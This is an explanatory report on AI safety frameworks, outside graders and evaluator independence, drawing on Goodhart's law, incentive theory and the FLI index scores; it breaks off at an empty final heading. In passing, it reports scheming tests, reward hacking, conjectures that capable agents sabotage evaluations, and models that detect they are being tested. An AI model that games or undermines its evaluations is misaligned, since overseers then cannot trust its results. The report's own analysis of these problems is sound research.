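# AI safety frameworks and the developers they judge: how published criteria change behaviour, and whether evaluators can stay independent

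## Which published frameworks are AI developers judged by, and who does the judging?

AI safety frameworks are policies in which the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models state which dangers they test for and what they will do if a danger reaches a given level. Typical dangers are a model that helps someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and a model that acts in ways its developer did not intend and cannot easily stop. The frameworks are one kind of published criteria, which include any standard, indicator, threshold or test used to judge a developer or its models. Outside groups grade developers on scorecards, testers report results for individual models, and legislatures in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules.

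Outsiders can check very little of what an AI developer does. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. A company can withhold how it trained a model, what its own tests showed and who decided to release it. So it matters who judges a company, about as much as which criteria they use.

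### Four kinds of criteria

In its own safety framework, a developer promises to add stronger safeguards or halt if a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk (a threshold). The developer measures what the model can do to determine whether it has reached that level. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, says it prototyped this approach. According to METR's *Updates*, it described the basic components in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies", and by February 2025 it could list published policies from eight companies. Anthropic still calls its own framework the Responsible Scaling Policy.

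The developer also assesses its own work. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of developers, internal teams usually test for dangerous capabilities first and then assess the safeguards. Outside parties can complement either stage.

An index is a scorecard on which an outside group grades several developers on the same indicators. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, ranging from risk assessment to information sharing, using public documents and an optional company survey. They gave letter grades on the American university scale, and the best overall grade was a C+. The Institute openly says that it aims to create "reputational pressure". It can publish without the companies' permission, but its panel sees little beyond what the companies choose to disclose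 and what journalists and researchers uncover.

Test suites assess a model rather than a company. A suite is a set of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The developer reports the results in a system card, the safety document that it issues with a new model. An early case appears in Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. Before OpenAI released its o1 model to the public in 2024, Apollo tested it for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, and OpenAI summarised the findings in o1's system card. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that a developer may respond to such results by making the model refuse certain requests or by postponing the release. But a card may give the reader little to check. Brundage and colleagues found that many omit the method, and that some do not even name the outside evaluators.

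Law adds criteria that developers did not choose. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, and an accompanying Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. Brundage and colleagues compared the Code with company policies across four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The Code fully covers the first three and partly covers social harms, while the company policies fully cover only information security. A developer can therefore satisfy its own framework without assessing some of the risks the Code covers.

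Illinois's SB 315, a July 2026 law, requires large developers to undergo annual audits by independent third parties from 2028, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

### First, second and third parties

Writers on AI use "third party" in at least three ways. The formal definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification. First parties include a developer that assesses itself, its investors and promoters, and any outside consultant it controls. A second party has a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. ISO/IEC's examples also include regulators who enforce consumer protection law. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

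Two papers on AI audits use other definitions of second and third parties, and they disagree about whether an auditor under contract to the developer can be a third party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a second party as a contractual counterparty, such as a public body that buys an AI system and checks it for bias. Auditors engaged specifically for an audit can still be third parties. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) is stricter, and counts anyone who audits under contract to the developer as a second party, including the big accounting firms. A third party must have no contractual relationship with the developer.

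The strict version would exclude nearly everyone who sees anything a company has not published. Developers grant that kind of access through bespoke contracts, as Brundage and colleagues note. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it too made agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI before it examined their internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A definition that groups METR with a consultancy on the developer's payroll does little to distinguish evaluators. Something close to ISO/IEC's definition is more practical: a third-party evaluator is an organisation that assesses a developer's models or practices and is neither part of the developer nor its customer or investor. An organisation can meet this definition without being free to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

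Some evaluators are still hard to classify. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would act as an embedded evaluator, one whose staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. NPR reported that Accenture already had another business relationship with Anthropic, which was to promote the adoption of Anthropic's AI tools by businesses. A literal reading of ISO/IEC's examples would make Accenture a first party, because they count a promoter as one.

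Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model or company, such as by running a hacking test on a model. They use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's claim that it ran that test. "Assessment" covers both. They define an audit as a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims against the evidence.

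Four organisations recur in this field, and they differ a lot in how they live:

- METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Donations pay for most of its work, though AI companies give it large amounts of free model use.
- Apollo Research specialises in scheming. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It now has investors, and it offers a tool for monitoring AI agents alongside its evaluations of developers' models.
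- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release, as its American counterpart does. Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. AISI also belongs to an international network of such institutes, which writes guidance for third-party evaluators.
- The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. For its index it gathers evidence on companies' practices and leaves the grading to its panel.

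### The loop between criteria and developers

These bodies judge developers, but they also influence them, and the influence runs in both directions. The history of safety frameworks shows the steps:

1. Somebody publishes a criterion. METR described the components of a responsible scaling policy in 2023.
2. Developers respond. Many of them wrote policies on the same idea.
3. Scores change. The Future of Life Institute's index now has a separate domain for safety frameworks, and Anthropic's "comparatively established" one helped it to the highest overall grade.
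4. Somebody revises the criterion, often with the developers' help. Developers rewrite their own frameworks (the index's reviewers complain that several have weakened earlier pledges to pause), and the Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance on how outsiders should assess its own member firms.

Developers then respond to the revised version, and the cycle repeats. This is not sinister in itself. Developers know their systems better than anyone else does, and there would be little point in publishing a criterion that changed nobody's behaviour. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar cycle with benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability. Scores influence researchers, customers and investors, whose responses change what later evaluations measure.

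The loop can fail at two points. The first is that the score stops tracking safety. Dave and colleagues built a simulation of the market for AI models that makes the mechanism easy to see, although its yardstick is the satisfaction of users rather than safety as such. Each simulated developer has six capabilities, including coding, communication and safety. Its expected score on a benchmark is a weighted sum of the six:

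expected score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆

Here each c is the level of one capability and each w is the weight that the benchmark gives it. The model's value to users is also a weighted sum of these capabilities, but the weights reflect users' needs. Suppose that coding has a weight of 0.5 in the benchmark and 0.2 in users' needs. A ten-point gain in coding then adds five points to the score and two to the value users receive. The simulated developers cannot see the benchmark's exact weights, but they learn from their results which investments raise the score fastest. The simulation shows that a gap between score and value can open up without anybody cheating, which is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it is not evidence of how large the gap is in real life.

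The second point of failure is that the evaluator stops being free to say so. METR was unusually frank about this in its 2026 risk report, writing that its work depends on good relations with companies and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator would often omit such claims anyway, but readers cannot tell whether METR did so out of care or to protect its relations with companies.

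This seems the more serious of the two failures. People can fix a score that has drifted away from safety, as long as someone with access notices the drift and is free to report it.

### Five questions about independence

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. This definition is too coarse for AI evaluation, because a developer may control some parts of the work and not others. Kalkar and colleagues consider these parts separately and argue that developers largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) add that an independent evaluator must be able to use its own judgement and communicate its findings without undue influence, which also requires the means to run and repeat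 its tests over time.

Five questions cover most of what matters about who judges AI developers: who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who controls access, who controls publication, and who can act on the result.

Developers usually choose who judges them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluations with privileged access happen when a company opts in or commissions them. The Future of Life Institute is an exception because it picks its own panel and can grade a company from public material even if the company doesn't cooperate.

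Payment to evaluators is harder to trace than it looks, because an evaluator that accepts no money can still receive benefits it could lose. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Access includes time and equipment as well as the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

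Adan and colleagues describe a joint test of AI agents in 2025, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. There is no record that the institute ran the models. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it were never more than partly independent. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from their framework, which treats control of resources as a condition of independence. Still, the distinction between contributing to an evaluation and controlling it is useful, and it also applies to an evaluator in London or San Francisco who works on a developer's servers.

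Developers often have partial control over what evaluators publish. The companies in METR's 2026 exercise had no right to approve the public report, but they had a redaction right, the contractual power to remove information from what an evaluator publishes, over non-public material about themselves. Each company could also have left the exercise silently at any point before it approved such material for release.

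The power to act on a result is easy to overlook, perhaps because it lies outside the evaluation. Under a safety framework, the developer decides whether to halt. An index relies on embarrassing developers into acting. Even a law may not require developers to submit to evaluation. California passed SB 813 in September 2026 to let the state designate qualified verification organisations. The law does not require any developer to use one, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, so an evaluator could satisfy the state of its expertise and independence and still never receive a model to examine.

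## Why does publishing a criterion change the behaviour it measures?

People change their behaviour when they know how others will judge it, which social scientists call reactivity. The change may improve what the judges care about, or only the score. Most of the theory concerns the second outcome, and its best-known version came from central banking.

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many of them set targets for the quantity of money. Each country picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most reliably, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts this in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry on his own remark. He writes that the oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of the trouble, but that the relationships seemed to break down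 worst for the measures governments had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the law to a paper on British monetary management that he presented there in July 1975.

Goodhart meant his law as a throwaway line, and he admits it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In a less quoted part of his entry, he adds that authorities that set a target want to show they have met it, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. An evaluator whose reputation depends on its own criterion faces the same temptation.

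The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the same decade from studying social programmes. Under Campbell's law, the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell went further than Goodhart by including damage to the activity itself. A broken monetary relationship is no longer much use to a central bank, but in Campbell's examples the police and the schools get worse. Where officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator found that contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains had taught the children the answers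 to questions on the final test.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written nearly the same thing a year earlier. Her wording is a little too strong, because a measure can lose much of its accuracy and still be useful. Some later definitions are too broad. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines the law as the observation that measuring something changes behaviour. That is a better definition of reactivity, which includes changes for the better.

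### Four ways for a measure to go wrong

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four types. The safety-framework examples below are invented.

- **Regressional.** A score reflects the goal plus something else, so anyone who picks the highest score also picks up a lot of the something else. Suppose that a framework's grade out of 100 reflects the quality of the policy plus luck, that the two vary equally and that the average grade is 50. A framework with a grade of 80 then has an expected quality of only about 65.
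- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds in the normal range fails outside it. Among ordinary frameworks, the ones with more thresholds may well come from more careful companies. A developer that writes 400 thresholds has a document that its staff cannot apply in an emergency.
- **Causal.** The score and the goal go together only because something else produces both. Companies with strong safety teams publish detailed frameworks because those teams write them. A company with no such team can copy the document, and it will have the detail without the safety.
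- **Adversarial.** Somebody with different aims exploits the measure. A framework might require stronger safeguards once a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks. A developer in a hurry to release could test its model with poor tools and too little time, and truthfully report that it solved 45%.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, treats the regressional form as the easiest to correct for. A grader can use Bayes' theorem to discount high scores, as in the example above. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp and may come with little or no warning.

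*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems right, at least for published criteria, because in the regressional case nobody has changed their behaviour. A grader who kept the criterion secret would overrate the top scorer just as much. The extremal form can also arise from selection alone. Publication matters most in the causal and adversarial cases, where a developer knows what the graders reward and acts on it.

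The labels are also easy to apply too quickly. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, call the four forms "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" until somebody demonstrates the mechanism. If a highly graded developer turned out to be unsafe, any of the four might be the reason, and the remedies differ. Discounting high grades helps when the grade was partly luck, but it does very little about a developer that deliberately ran a weak test.

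El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further effort to improve a flawed measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, meaning how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If a criterion can misjudge a developer by a few points at most, pursuing a high score does limited harm. Long tails are more dangerous because there may be rare ways to score extremely well with no safety at all, and developers are more likely to find them the harder they search for points.

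Perhaps nobody knows in advance when pursuing a criterion will start to do damage. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues this about the objectives that developers use to train AI models. Applying the argument to companies and published criteria is only an analogy, though the central banks of the 1970s also discovered their breaking point by passing it.

### Rewarding one task when several matter

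In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Workers whose pay depends on measured results shift their effort towards the tasks that are easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test results can therefore expect them to put less effort into whatever the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do better to tie pay only weakly to measured results, or even to pay a fixed wage.

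An invented example shows the mechanism at work on an AI developer. The developer has 10 units of effort to divide between documentation, d, and safeguards, s. Documentation helps safety slightly, because staff can follow written procedures, but safeguards do most of the work:

true safety = 0.1d + s

Outside graders read the documents closely and see little of the safeguards, so they award:

score = d + 0.5s

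If the developer starts from an even split and then moves everything into documentation, its score rises from 7.5 to 10 and true safety falls from 5.5 to 1. If the graders verify the safeguards, so that the score becomes d + 1.5s, the developer scores highest by putting everything into safeguards, and true safety reaches 10.

| Effort on documentation / safeguards | Score when graders mostly read | Score when graders verify | True safety |
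|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 / 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 / 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The developer in this example has become good at being graded, which is a separate skill. Strathern (2000) made the same observation about British universities in *The Tyranny of Transparency*. She wrote that the audits appeared to test how well academics performed, but everyone knew they really tested how amenable academics were to being audited.

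The all-or-nothing swing occurs because the formulas are linear, so the tenth hour on a task is worth as much as the first. With diminishing returns, the developer puts some effort into both tasks. If we replace d and s with their square roots in all three formulas, the best split under the first score is 8 units on documentation and 2 on safeguards. Compared with an even split, this raises the score by only about 5% but lowers true safety by about 31%. Verification still helps, but it moves the split only to about 3 units on documentation and 7 on safeguards, because the graders continue to give documentation too much weight.

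The argument so far has assumed that the developer cares only about its score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) drops that assumption. It adapts Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI agents that score well in training without doing what their developers wanted. Applying the adapted model to companies is again an analogy, but the mathematics does not depend on whether the party being evaluated is a machine or a firm.

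In the model, work has N qualities that matter and the evaluation covers K of them, where K is smaller than N. Each quality has a true weight w, and each evaluated quality also has a reward weight r. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the real objective. The agent then behaves as if the weights were:

- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluation covers
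- (1 − λ)w for a quality that it leaves out

We can now calculate how sincere the developer in the worked example would need to be to build safeguards. Under the first score and the straight-line formulas, its weight on documentation is 0.1 + 0.9λ and its weight on safeguards is 1 − 0.5λ. The developer therefore builds safeguards when λ is below about 0.64 and puts everything into documentation when λ is above it. The exact figure applies only to this example, but a published score could plausibly be harmless for years and then become harmful when competition makes a company care more about how it looks.

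Wang and Huang give proofs for two propositions:

1. Whenever the evaluation leaves something out and the agent pays it any attention, the agent puts too little effort into the omitted qualities (strictly, no more than the ideal amount) and the result is worse than it could have been. The proof assumes diminishing returns and a limited budget of effort.
2. For agents that use tools, coverage shrinks towards zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number. The reason is that pairs of tools interact. If every pair adds one quality that needs checking, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 20 tools bring at least 210.

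One part of the second proposition also looks weaker than the rest. Wang and Huang say that distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a fixed share of unevaluated qualities. This relies on distortion growing with the unevaluated share, but the first proposition, which they cite for this, shows only that some distortion exists. Their claim about shrinking coverage is better supported than the abstract's statement that the problem grows "without bound".

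Wang and Huang state a corollary that better coverage and a more sincere agent each increase the other's value. They give an intuitive argument for it but no proof.

Wang and Huang then offer two conjectures, which they label as unproven. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent will move beyond gaming a fixed evaluation and also spend effort on making the evaluation worse, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. They name these two stages after Goodhart and Campbell. The second is that there may be a range of capability in which a more capable agent produces worse results for the people it works for, because the damage it does to the evaluation outweighs its extra ability. Both conjectures depend on an assumption that Wang and Huang call plausible but not undeniable, and they have not verified one of the conditions that a full proof would need. It would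 be a mistake to cite the conjectures as results about AI models, let alone about companies.

### Law schools and cars

The best-known study of reactivity concerns American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year with a published formula. At the time of the study, reputation surveys made up 40% of the score, admissions selectivity 25%, graduates' employment and bar-exam results 20%, and resources 15%. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, other administrators and students about how the rankings affected them. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) sets out their framework, and their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on more than 200 interviews.

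They describe two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a difference that began as noise can become real. A school that drops a few places attracts weaker applicants the next year, which lowers its selectivity, and the people who fill in reputation surveys have seen the old rankings. The second is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into a single number. Once every school has a rank, a school that specialises in training local public defenders is seen only as a lower-ranked school, and its specialism is overlooked.

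Law schools responded by shifting money and staff time towards what the formula measured. They gave more scholarships to applicants with high admission-test scores and fewer to those in financial need. Careers staff tracked down graduates for the employment figures in time they could have spent advising students. Some schools gamed the rules more directly by hiring their own unemployed graduates for short periods, or by admitting students with low test scores to part-time programmes because the formula then counted only full-time students. The magazine later began to count part-time students too.

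Interviews are good evidence that these things happened and of why people did them, but weaker evidence of how much legal education suffered overall, because there was no independent measure of its quality to compare with the rankings. The European car market did have an independent measure.

From the 1990s until 2017, European regulators measured the fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions of new cars in a laboratory test. Each car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, following a published pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew. *From Laboratory to Road* (2018 update), by the research nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the official figures with on-road data for about 1.3 million cars. The data came from 15 sources in eight countries, including drivers' fuel logs and company fuel cards. Cars new in 2001 emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the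 road than in the laboratory, and cars new in 2017 emitted 39% more.

Much of the gap's growth came from manufacturers making more use of leeway in the test procedure, such as how they prepared a car and its tyres. Some came from technology that saves more fuel in the laboratory than in ordinary driving. For example, an engine that switches off when the car stops does very well on a test cycle in which the car is stationary for a lot of the time. The gap widened especially quickly after 2009, when the European Union adopted binding emission limits, and it levelled off around 2015. This fits Campbell's law, which predicts that a measure becomes more distorted as more depends on it.

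But the official figures were not worthless. Average official emissions fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 119 in 2017. Adding the gap for each year gives roughly 184 and 165 grams on the road. Emissions therefore fell by 30% on paper and by about 10% in reality. A regulator who trusted the test would have been badly wrong about the size of the improvement, and a critic who dismissed the whole thing as gaming would have missed that there was one. (This calculation can't show how much of the real improvement was due to the test and the limits, since fuel prices and ordinary engineering progress also played a part.)

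### Publication can also improve practice

Published criteria can do good as well as harm. For example, a small developer that has never thought about how to protect its models from theft can learn from a good criterion what a competent company would do. METR's description of responsible scaling policies helped many developers in a similar way.

Criteria also help developers coordinate. Each may be willing to spend a month on safety testing only if its rivals do too. A shared standard makes it easier to see who is doing the testing, though it doesn't remove this problem.

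Publishing results can also change behaviour through shame. Some of the better evidence comes from Wisconsin, where Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler compared hospitals whose safety and quality results appeared in a public report with others that received their results privately or not at all. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003) found that publication led hospitals to work more on improvement, particularly if they had scored badly. Hospitals that received private reports also learned where they were weak, so publicity seems to have had an effect beyond that of the information. A follow-up in 2005 found improvement in the clinical area that the report covered. The hospitals believed that the report would affect their public image, and surveys suggested that it did.

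Published targets had more mixed effects in English hospitals. In the early 2000s the government set targets for waiting times, including a four-hour limit in emergency departments, and managers' jobs depended on meeting them. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* reports Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's finding that hospitals drafted in extra staff for the measurement period and cancelled scheduled operations elsewhere. Hospitals also kept patients waiting in ambulances until managers were sure of seeing them within four hours, and put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Yet Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had no equivalent regime of targets and sanctions, and found that the English policy had reduced long waits for planned treatment. The targets probably did help patients with planned operations, but they made things worse for some people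 in ambulances.

### Telling gaming from improvement

Similar pressure produced better obstetric care in Wisconsin and queues of ambulances in England. Strategic classification, a branch of computer science, tries to predict when to expect each kind of outcome. It studies how people change their behaviour to get a better result when they know the rule they will be judged by, such as a formula for granting loans. A borrower who pays off debts has improved, because they are now more likely to repay the loan, but one who opens extra accounts only because the formula counts them has gamed the rule.

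*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) shows that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. The designer has to know which of the rewarded features actually cause the outcome. Even if safe companies tend to have long frameworks or large safety teams, a grader still has to establish that lengthening the framework or enlarging the team makes a company safer. Rewarding features that don't cause safety would be an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal form of Goodhart's law. For many of the indicators used to grade AI companies, there is little evidence that improving the indicator makes the company safer.

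In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model people who choose among activities, each of which produces some of the features that a judge can observe. For example, a student can raise an exam mark by studying or by cheating. They prove that a judge can induce an activity only if no mix of other activities produces at least as much of every observed feature with less effort. If a suitable rule exists, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough.

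Their result explains why the second score in the worked example needed verification and not just bigger weights. If graders only read documents, a developer can describe excellent safeguards with much less work than it takes to build them. Tripling the weight on safeguards would encourage developers to improve the descriptions rather than the safeguards themselves. Graders need evidence that good writing cannot produce, such as the results of their own attempts to get past the safeguards.

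Improvement should therefore dominate when the criterion rewards things that cause safety and doing those things is the easiest way to earn the points. Wang and Huang note that neglected qualities suffer less when they also benefit from work on the measured ones. For example, a company that hires a security team to pass one check on access controls will probably become better defended in ways that nobody grades. How much the company cares about safety for its own sake also matters, since only that directs effort to what graders cannot see.

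Gaming should dominate in the opposite conditions, and also as the stakes rise. A company may earn its first points through easy, real improvements, such as appointing someone to be responsible for incidents, but then find the next real improvement much harder than the next cosmetic one. A criterion can therefore work well when it is new and badly ten years later, even if its wording stays the same. Holmström and Milgrom's advice about weak rewards applies here. Modest embarrassment over a poor grade may be a safer incentive than a legal minimum score for selling a product, unless the people who set the score can check whether the improvements behind it are real.

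On this reasoning, published criteria for AI developers should work best for practices that are easy to verify and hard to fake, such as letting outsiders test a model before release. They should work worst for judging how good a company's safeguards are, at least while graders rely mainly on the company's own account.

The problem is harder for tests of the models themselves, because test questions can end up in a model's training data (contamination) and some models can tell when they are being tested. In both cases, raising the score may again be easier than improving the model.

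The car researchers could measure how far the official score had drifted from actual fuel use because drivers kept fuel logs that manufacturers did not control and that did not count towards the score. An equivalent for AI would be a record of how often safeguards fail in ordinary use, kept by someone other than the developer and not counted in the grade.

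## What have developers changed after outside groups published grades?

Outside groups began grading AI developers in 2023, when Stanford researchers scored them on transparency. The Future of Life Institute began grading them on safety in December 2024. Companies have mostly responded by disclosing more about themselves. They have less often changed how they test or protect their models, and when they have, new laws, earlier promises and bad press also contributed.

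### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* covered six companies. The Institute has since published the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* and the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, and it changed the set of companies, the indicators and the reviewers each time.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Companies that answered the survey |
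|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

(Z.ai is a Chinese developer that was called Zhipu AI at the time of the first two editions.)

The basic procedure has stayed the same. The Institute's staff sort the evidence by indicator, and the reviewers grade each company in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converts the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain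 and then averages the six domain scores.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
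| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

In July 2026 Anthropic got a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The average score of the six companies that appear in every edition rose over a year from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, and has since fallen slightly to 1.63.

Letter grades and ranks make some small changes in score look large. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C after losing 0.03 of a point, apparently because the Institute rounds down. (One passage of the July 2026 report still gives it a C+.) Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions. Its score increased by 0.22, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai, the two companies that had been just ahead of it, both fell so far.

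### How much of the movement came from the index

Anthropic's biggest jump came between the first two editions, when its grade in the domain now called information sharing rose from a D+ to an A- in seven months. That rise accounts for between two-thirds and nine-tenths of its overall gain. The Institute also changed the domain's indicators between those editions. The 2024 version had five, including lobbying, testimony to policymakers and the company's score on Stanford's transparency index. Only one of the five, leaders' public statements about catastrophic risk, has a clear successor among the six indicators of July 2025. The new ones included whether a company publishes its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a chatbot. Anthropic may well have become more open in those seven months, but it was also graded on different criteria.

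DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and fell back to 0.47 within a year, although the company never answered the survey or published a safety framework. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute had conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric", because it rewards self-regulation and disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. By December it was giving reviewers background on Chinese regulation, which may explain the rise. It still provided that background in July 2026, so the fall needs another explanation. DeepSeek may have become less safe, but it discloses so little that the half-point drop looks more like noise. That drop is more than twice the size of Meta's improvement.

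The reviewers also change: two left after the December 2025 edition and one joined. If seven reviewers grade everything and one is replaced by someone who grades a full letter lower, every company's average falls by about 0.14 of a point. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether anything like this happened.

New indicators add a further problem. For July 2026, the Future of Life Institute added military use of AI and the handling of major safety incidents to the current-harms domain. According to the Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on it. Anthropic's grade in the domain still rose from C+ to B-.

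### What graded companies object to

Mistral, a French company that came last in the index in July 2026, publishes its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for download. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it complained that the index penalises this approach. Mistral said that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models anyone can examine are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

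The complaint has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is very hard once users have the weights. Companies get no credit on any of the 37 indicators for letting outsiders inspect the weights. But Mistral could have published a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy while still releasing its weights, and it had neither.

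Axios also cautioned that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. These concerns don't make the grades wrong, since people who worry about a danger may be good at spotting it, but they do show in the choice of indicators. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the Institute recruited signatories for that statement. A company could publish everything it knows and still decline to sign, so the indicator measures agreement with the Institute more than openness.

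Another of the ten is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. In 2024 a company that did not engage with the survey lost one grade step in the same domain. xAI and Z.ai, the two companies that answered that year, tied for the highest grade in that domain, a C, though the penalty can explain only part of their lead. A company could avoid the penalty without giving good answers. The Future of Life Institute printed xAI's reply to a question on whether it had an internal audit team: "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings to see what's happening."

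### Disclosure and practice

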